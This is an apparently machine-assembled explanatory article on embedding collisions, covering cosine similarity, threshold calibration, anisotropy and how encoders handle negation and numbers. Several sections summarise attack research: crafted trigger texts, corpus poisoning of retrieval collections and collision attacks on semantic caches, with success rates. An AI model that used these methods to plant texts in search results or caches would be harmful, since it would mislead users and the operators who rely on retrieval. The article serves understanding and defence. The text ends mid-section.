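# Embedding collisions: how different texts get near-identical vectors, and what that means for retrieval, recommendation and identity

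## What is a text embedding, and when do two of them collide?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder calculates from a piece of text. The list is always the same length for a given encoder, often several hundred numbers, whether the text is a three-word search query or a page of a manual. Engineers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare meanings by arithmetic, which is fast and works even when two texts have no words in common. Search engines, chatbots that look things up before they answer, recommendation feeds and some tools for guessing who wrote a text all rely on this.

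This works as long as texts with similar numbers have similar meanings, and sometimes they don't. Suppose an encoder gives nearly the same numbers to "take the tablets before meals" and "never take the tablets before meals". The software would treat them as the same instruction, though a reader would not. Such a pair is an embedding collision. Collisions happen by accident, but people also create them on purpose.

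### From words to a vector

Before an encoder processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization* (2026), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes how byte-pair encoding builds that vocabulary. The method starts with single characters, counts which two neighbouring units occur together most often in a collection of text, merges them into one new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words tend to become one token and rare words several.

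The encoder is a neural network that computes one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. These vectors must then be combined into one. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) uses a typical method. It cuts each text off at 512 tokens, averages the token vectors from the network's last layer and scales the average to length one. Other encoders instead use the vector of a special marker token that software adds to the text. The final vector has the same number of entries for a sentence as for a full page, and a good deal of detail can be lost.

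Contrastive training makes similar texts land close together, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes it as the dominant recipe for modern encoders. The trainers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and mix in texts that don't. At each step the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the vectors of paired texts move closer together and those of mismatched texts move apart. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with single words. One training step moves "apricot" towards "jam", which occurs near it in a sentence, and away from "Tolstoy", which the program picked at random.

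*Neurograf v1* (2026), a paper on a family of Romanian language models, describes using about 1.2 million text pairs to turn two text generators, of 160 million and 560 million parameters, into encoders. It warns against reading much into high accuracy on such pairs, since telling them apart is far easier than finding the right passage in a large real collection. The warning applies to encoders generally. Training determines where an encoder places texts like those in its training pairs, but guarantees nothing about a text unlike any of them.

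### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compute it, start with the dot product: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. Then divide by the lengths of both vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

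$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Jurafsky and Martin represent each word with three numbers, which count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it. "Information" gets (5, 3982, 3325), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "cherry" gets (442, 8, 2). The dot product of "information" and "digital" is 5×5 + 3982×1683 + 3325×1670, or 12,254,481. Dividing this by the product of the two vectors' lengths, about 5,188 and 2,371, gives a cosine of .996. For "information" and "cherry" the cosine is .018. If "digital" appeared twice as often and all three of its numbers doubled, its dot product with "information" would double too, but the cosine would stay at .996.

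So the dot product favors longer vectors, while cosine depends only on direction. The choice makes no difference for many encoders, because they already scale their output to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) covers nineteen encoders, of which ten were trained for cosine comparison, and several of those ten scale their output this way.

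A person can read the vectors in the textbook example because each position counts a known word. The positions in a modern embedding have no clear interpretation, so an engineer who looks at two colliding vectors learns little about what went wrong.

### What systems do with the score

One use of the score is ranking. The system embeds every stored item in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the k stored items that score highest, called the top-k. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched by a search, usually works this way. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the basic procedure. Engineers split documents into chunks of, say, 100 tokens. When someone asks what year *The Magic Flute* premiered, the retriever fetches the top-k chunks, the software puts them into a prompt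 with the question, and a language model writes the answer. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the query and each passage together and reorders the first results. It is more accurate but too slow to run over a whole collection. Ranking only compares passages' scores with each other, so the system returns k passages even when nothing in the collection is relevant.

The other use is a similarity threshold. The operator picks a number, and the system treats two texts as matching whenever their score reaches it, no matter how many other texts also match. A question-and-answer site can merge duplicate questions this way, and a semantic cache can reuse a stored answer for a new question that looks the same. Because the threshold turns a similarity score into a yes or a no, a small error in the score can change the result.

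Recommender systems can use the score in both ways, and not only for text. A course at Calvin University gives movies and users, as well as words and sentences, as examples of things one can embed. A shop might compute an item's vector from its description, its sales history or both, compute each customer's vector from past purchases, and show each customer the nearest items. It might also apply a threshold to decide whether two listings are the same product. A collision between two descriptions matters more when more of the item's vector comes from the description.

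### What counts as a collision

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) described semantic collisions as "dissimilar inputs that produce similar model outputs". They called this the "inverse" of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would see no real change, yet the model gives a different, wrong output. Their term "semantic collision" covers any model that scores two texts for similarity, including models that process both texts together and never produce separate vectors. An embedding collision is the narrower case in which an encoder embeds each text on its own and the two vectors come out nearly equal.

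A weakness of this definition is that someone has to decide whether the texts differ in meaning. Song and colleagues barred their search from using the content words of the target, the text that the crafted one had to match, and the 500 to 2,000 vocabulary words that the model scored as most similar to it. They then checked the results with BERTScore, an automatic measure of shared meaning. On every task, the crafted texts got negative values and genuine matches got positive ones. But BERTScore itself compares vectors from a language model, so it is an odd way to check whether texts with similar vectors differ in meaning. That hardly matters for strings of obvious nonsense, but human readers would have been better judges of fluent crafted texts.

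In an exact collision, two texts get identical vectors. Truncation can easily cause this. If the encoder drops everything after token 512, two contracts that differ only in clauses after that point get the same embedding. In a near collision, the vectors differ, but too little to change what the system does. The cutoff depends on the system, since a cosine similarity of 0.9 might be below one operator's threshold and above another's.

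Collisions can be accidental, arising from the encoder and ordinary language, or deliberate. To create a deliberate one, an attacker searches for a trigger, a run of words that moves a text's embedding towards the target when added to the text. The attacker can try thousands of candidates and keep the best one, whereas everyday text isn't selected this way. A low rate of accidental collisions in everyday use is therefore weak evidence that an encoder resists attacks.

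The difficulty of forcing a collision also depends on how many queries the text must match. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) describe an attacker who knows the exact queries, another who knows only their subject (a public figure, for instance), and a third who wants to appear in the results for any query. They consider the problem solved for an attacker targeting a single known query, because their crafted passages consistently rank first. Matching many queries is harder because a text has only one vector, which can't be close to all the query vectors unless they are already close to each other.

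### Encoders and hash functions

"Collision" also describes a failure of hash functions, which likewise turn data of any size into a fixed-length value that programmers can use as a fingerprint. There are more possible inputs than values, so some inputs must share one. A cryptographic hash makes such pairs hard to find by scattering its outputs. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a strict form of this requirement, in which flipping one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of 50%. An encoder, by contrast, should barely change a question's vector when someone rewords the question slightly.

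Zhang and colleagues conclude that a cache which looks up answers by embedding is inherently open to collision attacks. That is probably true of real encoders, but the contrast with hashing isn't enough to show it. An encoder can keep similar texts close without bringing dissimilar texts close, and a perfect one would. Keeping similar texts close does give an attacker feedback, though. An attacker learns nothing from a failed guess at a cryptographic hash, but one who swaps a word in a text and sees the cosine rise from .60 to .62 knows to keep the swap. Real encoders also make mistakes, so a patient attacker can use this feedback to search for dissimilar texts that the encoder places close together.

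### The 2020 experiments

Song and colleagues tested their idea on four tasks, with full access to each model's architecture and weights. Their gradient-based search produced several styles of text. For the unconstrained style, the search optimized only the similarity score and produced incoherent text. For the "natural" style, it also used a language model to keep the text fluent.

In paraphrase detection, where the model classifies whether two texts mean the same thing, it labelled crafted texts based on questions from the website Quora as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. For document retrieval, the researchers used newspaper articles and 50 query topics. They inserted crafted sentences into irrelevant articles from the bottom of a list of 1,000 candidates, and the median rank of those articles moved from 1,000 to about 10. The inserted sentences contained none of the query's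 own words, so the keyword part of the ranking could not explain the jump. The remaining tasks were response suggestion, where a model picks the next line of a conversation from a pool of candidates, and summarisation, where a model picks the sentences that best sum up a news article.

| Task | What counted as success | Unconstrained text | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection (Quora) | Model's score above 0.5 | 97.3% | 88.8% |
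| Document retrieval | Irrelevant article enters the top 10 | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Response suggestion | Crafted reply ranks first | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Summarisation | Crafted sentence ranks first | 99.4% | 30.4% |

Fluency cost the attacker something on every task, and a great deal on retrieval and summarisation.

The study's headline numbers are only partly evidence about embeddings. Of the models in the table, only the response-suggestion model embeds the two texts separately and takes their dot product, as an embedding-based retriever does. Its task also has the highest success rate of the four. The paraphrase and retrieval models process both texts together, more like a reranker than an encoder, and the summariser scores each sentence in the context of the whole article.

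The crafted texts also transferred poorly to different models. BERT and RoBERTa are two language models that researchers often build on. Unconstrained texts that Song and colleagues made for one BERT paraphrase model worked 64.5% of the time on another BERT model that differed only in its random training seed, but never on a RoBERTa model. An attacker using this method in 2020 therefore more or less needed a copy of the victim's model or a closely related one.

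### What an attacker can see, and where an attacker can write

That requirement has since become much easier to meet. White-box access means having the encoder's weights, which lets an attacker calculate how changing a token would move the vector. Many products run encoders that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one of them, MiniLM-L6, as of February 2025.

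An attacker with black-box access can only send texts to the encoder and see its outputs, and what they can do depends heavily on which outputs they see. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, assume an interface that returns the embedding itself, as OpenAI's does. With only that access, they got crafted texts retrieved nearly every time across 8 encoders and 11 test collections, for as little as $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's encoders. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues sees only the system's replies and how long they take, not the vectors or the threshold, but can practise on a public encoder first.

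An attacker also has to get the text into the system. Corpus poisoning means adding crafted texts to the collection that a system searches, without retraining any model, and many collections accept text from strangers. Ben-Tov and Sharif list Wikipedia, Reddit comments, open-source documentation, customer-service records and web pages. Chang and colleagues add email, since an attacker can put a text in someone's searchable inbox by sending them a message. In their attack, the attacker inserts a single item and cannot read the rest of the collection. Attacking a shared semantic cache requires even less access. The attacker types a prompt like any other user, and the system stores its response under that prompt's vector.

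Write access alone is of little use to an attacker, though. When Chang and colleagues added malicious text without a trigger to their 11 collections, ordinary queries never retrieved it.

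## How similar must two vectors be before a system treats the texts alike?

No single similarity threshold works for every encoder, because encoders differ in how high they score unrelated texts. As a control for their attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared toxic statements with 50 randomly chosen search queries, without adding the attack's trigger. The average cosine similarity was 0.685 ± 0.021 with the E5 encoder and 0.016 ± 0.062 with MiniLM.

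Suppose two texts score 0.7. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as they appear to be, this score is less than one standard deviation above E5's average for unrelated texts ((0.7 − 0.685) / 0.021 ≈ 0.7), but about eleven above MiniLM's ((0.7 − 0.016) / 0.062 ≈ 11). An engineer who moved a threshold of 0.7 from a MiniLM system to an E5 system would start matching about a quarter of unrelated pairs, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

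Rankings are affected much less. The unrelated statements had an average similarity of 0.685 under E5 but never reached its top ten results, because enough other passages scored higher. Under MiniLM, statements with the query pasted in averaged only 0.618 but reached the top ten for a third of the queries.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares the cosines from six encoders with human similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs. When one encoder gave pairs a cosine near 0.8, people rated those pairs 0.763 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For another encoder, the average was 0.189. People rated 24.5% of all the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The table shows how many pairs a threshold of 0.8 accepts under each encoder, and how many of the accepted pairs people also rated at 0.8 or higher.

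| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people rated at least 0.8 | The same, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.813 and 0.864, where 1 would mean the same order. They differ mainly in the scale of their scores, which calibration can largely correct. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted a rising S-shaped curve to 5,749 other rated pairs to convert a cosine into the rating people would be expected to give. Because the curve always rises, it never changes the order of two pairs. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.8 is about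 equally reliable under all six encoders, though people rated 15% to 20% of the accepted pairs below 0.8.

The calibrated scale depends on the ratings used to calibrate it. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the same curves gave scores that were too low on average. A calibrated score estimates how similar people find two texts, not how likely a cached answer to one question is to be right for the other.

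### Why unrelated texts score high

If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0. The typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the vector, which gives 0.051 for MiniLM's 384 entries and 0.036 for the 768 entries of many other encoders. MiniLM's measured figures, 0.016 ± 0.062, are close to this ideal, but E5's are far from it. Researchers call the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions anisotropy.

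Much of the baseline similarity between texts comes from a component that all of an encoder's vectors share. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the vectors of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a length of 1. If the vectors were evenly spread, their average would be close to zero. The mean vector had a length of 0.19 for MiniLM and 0.85 for the E5 model e5-large-instruct. The square of this length is the average cosine between two texts drawn at random from the sample, so the baseline is about 0.04 for MiniLM and 0.72 for the E5 model. Ben-Tov and Sharif got similar figures from different texts and a different E5 model.

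Researchers have proposed several causes, including a training setting called the temperature. Contrastive training divides each cosine by the temperature before comparing matched and mismatched pairs, and E5's developers set it to 0.01. A gap of 0.05 between two cosines then becomes a gap of 5, which is already large, so training does little to push unrelated texts further apart. Ren and colleagues cite work that instead attributes the effect to self-attention, the mechanism that adjusts each token's vector based on the others.

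A third proposed cause is that a few positions in the vector have oversized values, which dominate any dot product. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* reviews this work, including a study that linked such positions to how often tokens occur and another that found values in the thousands inside large language models. It also measures how much of the variation among an encoder's vectors falls in the single most variable position. By this measure, nine of the nineteen encoders it tested were crowded. On those nine, comparing the rank order of two vectors' entries matched the datasets' similarity labels better than cosine did, by an average of 0.053 in rank correlation. On the other ten, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost performance on the crowded encoders. This supports the explanation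 but doesn't prove it, because the step also removes anything else those directions encode.

Crowding in this sense is different from a long mean vector. The paper counts E5-large as well spread, although related E5 models give unrelated texts similarity scores of about 0.7. The shared component adds roughly the same amount to every score, so an encoder can have a high baseline and still rank texts well.

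### Subtracting the mean

The obvious correction is to subtract the mean vector μ from each embedding e and scale the result back to length one:

$$e'=\frac{e-\mu}{|e-\mu|}$$

If two texts each overlap with the mean vector μ to an average degree, subtracting μ from both embeddings changes their cosine from s to (s − |μ|²) / (1 − |μ|²). For e5-large-instruct, whose mean vector has length 0.85, a raw score of 0.72 drops to about 0 and 0.80 drops to 0.28. For MiniLM, whose mean vector has length 0.19, a raw score of 0.80 drops only to 0.79.

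Ren and colleagues also tried removing each vector's component along the mean, which is less sensitive to errors in estimating the mean. Across 38 encoders, classification improved clearly on 29 and worsened clearly on none, while retrieval improved on 22 and worsened on four. These counts probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors. The gains were also small. In a separate comparison of five encoders, the average score across all tasks rose by 0.62 percentage points for e5-large-instruct and fell by 0.05 for MiniLM. The correction mainly helps by making similarity scores easier for people to interpret.

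Full whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, lowered the scores of all five encoders, by up to 5.18 points. Some unevenness in the spread evidently carries useful information. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a trade-off in which similarity and retrieval tasks tend to benefit from an even spread, while classification and clustering benefit from tight groups.

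The cause of the crowding also matters. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened the passages in a collection and checked how many of the original search results remained. Repeating the same text crowded the vectors mildly and removed few of those results, while joining passages on different subjects crowded them strongly and removed many.

### Can the angle be meaningless?

Subtracting the mean assumes that the angles between vectors carry information. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that in some models the angles can be an arbitrary result of training. The paper studied matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to learn a vector for every user and item. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether that user will choose that item.

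Suppose a user has the vector (6, 2) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's dot products with the films are 8 and 4, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we triple each film's first entry and divide the user's first entry by three, the user becomes (2, 2) and the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot products are still 8 and 4, so the predictions are the same, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. If training scores only the predictions, both versions score equally well.

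Whether the vectors can be rescaled this way depends on regularisation, a penalty on large values during training. When the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item vectors, any such rescaling is allowed. Steck and colleagues worked out one extreme case in which every item had a cosine of exactly 0 with every other item. When the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but did not test any. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any reversible linear change of coordinates preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines.

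Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from training on one measure and then comparing with another. If training forces every item vector to have length one, a rescaling like the one above would generally break that constraint. Scaling the vectors to length one after training does not fix this, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions. Bouhsine accepts that the warning holds for recommender systems that train on dot products and then compare items by cosine.

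The proof has a gap, because the two films in the example can still have a cosine of either 0 or 0.8 when scaled to length one, without breaking the rule. This ambiguity disappears with many varied items, so the conclusion should hold in practice. It also covers most text encoders, since their training usually compares vectors by cosine. But a unique cosine doesn't necessarily measure meaning. E5's training used cosine throughout, and its unrelated texts still score 0.685.

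### How far a score can move

Once two texts have nearly the same vector, there is a firm limit on how differently a system can score them. Let a and b be their vectors, both of length one, with a cosine of c. The squared distance between them is

$$|a-b|^2=|a|^2+|b|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2c$$

Now compare both with a third vector t, also of length one. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the two scores differ by at most

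$$|a\cdot t-b\cdot t|=|(a-b)\cdot t|\le |a-b|\,|t|=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

*Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026) uses this bound to explain why a meaningless string can get the same search results as a real query. The bound doesn't depend on the third text, so it applies to every item in a collection, including items an attacker has never seen.

If the original score is above the threshold by more than the bound, the threshold decision cannot change. The top-ranked result is certain to stay first only if its lead is more than twice the bound, because its score could fall by the full bound while the runner-up's rises by as much.

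| Cosine between the two texts | Largest possible change in a score | Lead that guarantees first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which a query and its replacement have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the query scores 0.90 against one item and 0.50 against another, the replacement scores at least 0.759 against the first and at most 0.641 against the second. With a threshold of 0.75, the system still accepts the first item and ranks it above the second. If the query had scored 0.88 against the first item, the bound would no longer guarantee that the replacement would meet the threshold.

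The guarantee weakens quickly as the cosine falls. At 0.85, first place is certain only with a lead of 1.10, which is impossible unless the runner-up has a negative score. A crowded encoder leaves even less room for a large lead. Under E5, the range from a typical unrelated text to a perfect match is about 0.315, so even at a cosine of 0.99, the necessary lead of 0.28 would take up most of that range.

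### Why rankings survive anyway

In practice, rankings are far more stable than this. Gupta and colleagues replaced ordinary queries with strings of 64 meaningless fragments, optimised to match the queries' vectors. One test used CLINC150, a benchmark in which software must match a request to the right intent on a fixed list. With the BGE-base encoder, the average cosine between a request and its replacement was 0.852, too low to guarantee the same top result, but the top-ranked intent stayed the same 89.1% of the time.

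The bound describes the worst case, in which the difference between the two query vectors points straight along the item's vector. That is unlikely with hundreds of dimensions. At a cosine of 0.852, the difference has a length of about 0.54. If it pointed in a random direction among BGE-base's 768 dimensions, it would typically change a score by about 0.02. The median score of the top intent fell by 0.03, from 0.862 to 0.832, which is a little more than a random direction would typically produce but a small fraction of what the bound allows.

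Two items that match the same query usually resemble each other, so a change in the query tends to move both scores in much the same way. The rule about twice the bound instead assumes that the leader's score falls while the runner-up's rises. Applying the same inequality to the gap between their scores shows that the leader stays first if its lead exceeds the distance between the two query vectors multiplied by the distance between the two item vectors. If the items have a cosine of 0.8, the distance between them is 0.63. With a cosine of 0.97 between the queries, the lead needed is then 0.15 instead of 0.49.

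The measurements fit this explanation. In the CLINC150 test, 79.7% of the replacements scored lower against the top intent than the original request did, but that intent still ranked first for 89.0% of those. The drop was larger on SciFact, a benchmark for finding scientific documents. With the Qwen3-Embedding encoder, the average cosine between query and replacement was 0.720, and the median score of the top document fell from 0.663 to 0.556. The top document stayed first 60.3% of the time.

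Two texts can get the same search results even when the cosine similarity of their vectors is well below 0.9, so a study that counted only near-identical vectors as collisions would miss many pairs that a search system treats alike.

### What a sound measurement reports

A cosine of 0.95 between two texts is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated texts score under the same encoder. Those scores should come from the kind of text the system handles, because they can vary with the type of text even within one encoder. Gupta and colleagues compared random strings with real queries under Qwen3-Embedding and found an average cosine of 0.600 for CLINC150 requests but 0.196 for SciFact queries.

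For a search system, a rank measure is more informative than a raw similarity score. Attack studies usually use appeared@k, the share of queries for which at least one crafted text is among the top k results. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly set k to ten, the number of results on a typical first page. The figure also depends on the collection (8.8 million passages in their study), because a crafted text has to outrank the other texts in it.

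Gupta and colleagues instead counted how often the original query's first result appeared among the replacement's top k. This measures agreement with the original query, so a replacement that preserves a wrong result still counts as a success. With BGE-base on SciFact, the original queries ranked a correct document first only 60.0% of the time.

Controls test whether the crafted text causes the effect. Ben-Tov and Sharif's unrelated statements are one control, because they contain the attacker's message without the trigger. Gupta and colleagues tested random strings made from the same stock of fragments as their optimised strings. On CLINC150 with BGE-base, the random strings kept the original first result 0.8% of the time, against 89.1% for the optimised strings. Shuffling the fragments within each optimised string lowered that figure to 22.5%, so the match depended partly on the choice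 of fragments but mostly on their order.

When an attack is meant to work on many queries, the test should use queries that were not used to craft the text. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the text fits the queries used to make it. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker half of the queries on a subject and measured success on the other half.

Finally, someone has to check that the texts differ in meaning, and a reranker can help. When Gupta and colleagues passed the CLINC150 results through one, the original requests and their replacement strings had the same first result only 1.8% of the time. The reranker evidently did not treat the replacements as equivalent to the requests, though it may just handle nonsense badly.

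Fluent texts still need human raters, who must be asked a precise question. Tacheny suspects that the calibration carried over poorly because some raters judged whether sentences were similar and others judged whether they were related. "Book my flight to Oslo" and "cancel my flight to Oslo" are closely related, but a cache that gave both the same answer would be wrong. For a cache, raters should judge whether one answer would serve both texts.

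## Why do different texts get similar vectors when nobody intends it?

Some differences between texts disappear before the encoder runs. Software first cleans up the text and splits it into tokens, and the encoder works only from those tokens. If two texts produce the same tokens, they get exactly the same vector, and no similarity threshold can separate them.

### Differences lost before encoding

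Lower-casing is a common cause. Many encoders are based on the "uncased" version of BERT, which treats "english" and "English" as the same, according to its Hugging Face model card, *BERT base model (uncased)*. A shopper who searches for "Polish furniture" therefore gets the same results as one who searches for "polish furniture". The cleaning step for these models usually strips accents too. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation of a widely used tokenizer library, "Héllo WORLD" becomes "hello world".

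Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, often allows several ways to encode what looks like the same letter. An é can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form, which is usually helpful. But one type of normalisation, NFKC, also replaces special characters with plain ones. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10² cells" and "102 cells" become the same text.

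A tokenizer may also have no token for a character. In another example from Hugging Face, an emoji in a greeting becomes an "unknown" token. Every other character missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary becomes the same token, so if the thumbs-up and thumbs-down emojis are both missing, two messages that differ only in those emojis get the same vector. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this because they break any character into bytes, and the vocabulary can include all 256 possible bytes.

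Length limits also make long documents collide if they differ only after the cutoff. According to Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings*, Google's service uses at most 2,048 tokens of each text and silently drops the rest. Google Cloud's *TextEmbeddingPredictionParams* adds that this truncation is the default, and that an operator who turns it off gets an error for long texts instead.

It can even be unclear where an encoder cuts off a text. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001 pointed out that an encoder's documentation gave one limit and its tokenizer settings another. The same two documents can therefore collide in a program that uses one limit but not in a program that uses the other.

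An engineer can find all of these collisions by comparing token lists, without running the encoder. Collisions between texts whose tokens differ are harder to find.

### Negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original, but eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth scored the two equally. BGE-base gave the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88.

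Cao then used software to negate one sentence from each pair in a standard set of sentence pairs rated for similarity. When people had rated a pair between 0.8 and 1, the encoders scored the original pair above the sentence and its negation in 77.25% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the sentence and its negation scored higher 51.57% of the time. For pairs rated below 0.2, they scored higher 99.27% of the time, but this is less worrying because most readers would probably call "The horse is white" and "the horse is not white" more alike than two sentences on different subjects.

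Changing one word has even less effect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word example about grants for Fulbright scholars. With the encoder SONAR, the original sentence had a cosine of 0.96 with a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 with a negated version.

A negation usually adds one word, though, while a paraphrase replaces many. In these comparisons, the encoder might therefore be responding to the number of changed words and not to the type of change. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tested this with 20 original sentences and nine encoder configurations. Reversals shared about 72% of their distinct tokens with the original, and full restatements only 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did. But when the test controlled for word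 overlap, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Contrary to a common claim, negation does affect the vectors that encoders produce, but the number of words two texts share affects them more. This doesn't help an operator much, because people normally reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, which leaves the vectors similar.

Cao's proposed remedy also suggests that the vectors contain information about negation. It leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the positions in the vector that best separate negations from paraphrases. This handled negation considerably better, which would be impossible if the vectors contained no information about it.

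Some small edits may be harder for encoders to detect than negation. *ALEE* (2026) tested encoders in many languages on pairs of texts that differ by one small edit. Negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect. Encoders did worse when the edit swapped two roles, replaced a word with its opposite or replaced it with a more general term, and no encoder was perfect.

### Numbers and names

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests encoders on 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, a question might be "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with one answer saying that the investor Alice owns 20% and the other saying she owns 5%. An encoder gets a question right if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question.

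Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Those built from large language models averaged 56%, and older designs 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number, averaging 62% for decimals such as 0.8 but 50.0% for four-digit whole numbers. The best score on any format was 74.2%.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that the two answers collide. The encoder might give "20%" and "5%" clearly different vectors that don't reflect which number is above 15. The test measures whether the vectors are useful for comparing numbers, which requires more than telling them apart.

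Deng and colleagues attribute these similar vectors to training that concentrates on the meaning of whole sentences and paragraphs. This fits contrastive training, where most of the mismatched texts are about different subjects, so an encoder can separate them by subject alone. Unless the trainers include mismatched pairs that differ only in a number or a "not", little in the training pushes the vectors of such texts apart.

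The evidence on names is mixed. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that an author's name has a substantial effect on a document's embedding, and that changing capitals, accents or name order typically altered that effect by less than 12%. But *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) tested 50 names that combined some form of "John" with different surnames, and found that the dot products of embeddings for different people overlapped heavily with those for the same person.

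Cosine separated the two groups much better, but the test was easy because every "same person" comparison matched a text with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. Some pairs of different Johns still scored about 0.9, and a real system would have to distinguish those pairs from two different descriptions of the same John.

### Who did what to whom

An encoder that averaged a fixed vector for each word would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" identical embeddings, because they contain the same words. Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context before averaging, so the two embeddings differ, though often only slightly.

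*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) tried to fix this by training an encoder to treat such near misses as mismatches. The encoder learned to reject those particular rearrangements but became significantly worse at retrieval on other kinds of text. The paper argues that making a single vector more sensitive to structure makes it worse at matching texts by subject, though a better mix of training data might reduce the loss.

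Even an encoder that registers a change of roles can return the wrong document. Let q be the query's vector and a and b the vectors of two documents. The first document leads by q·a − q·b, which equals q·(a − b). If someone swaps the roles in the query and its vector becomes q′, the new lead is

$$q'\cdot(a-b)=q\cdot(a-b)+(q'-q)\cdot(a-b)$$

For the second document to win, the last term must be negative and larger in size than the original lead. If the query's vector moves at right angles to a − b, that term is zero and the ranking stays the same, however far the vector moves. *When Direction Matters* (2026) reached this conclusion by keeping the query and the two documents fixed and changing only the roles in an accompanying instruction. The encoders could represent the direction of a relationship, but the ranking reversed only when the change in the query's vector lined up strongly with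 the difference between the documents' vectors.

### The contest that exposed "lucrarea"

Some collisions have little to do with meaning. A 2024 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, gave people a reason to look for them. Contestants received texts that a language model had rewritten and had to guess the instruction the model had followed. According to *Business Understanding*, one contestant's notes, there were about 1,300 hidden test items. The organisers embedded each guess and the true instruction with the encoder sentence-t5-base, then scored the guess by cubing the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Cubing was meant to penalise wrong guesses.

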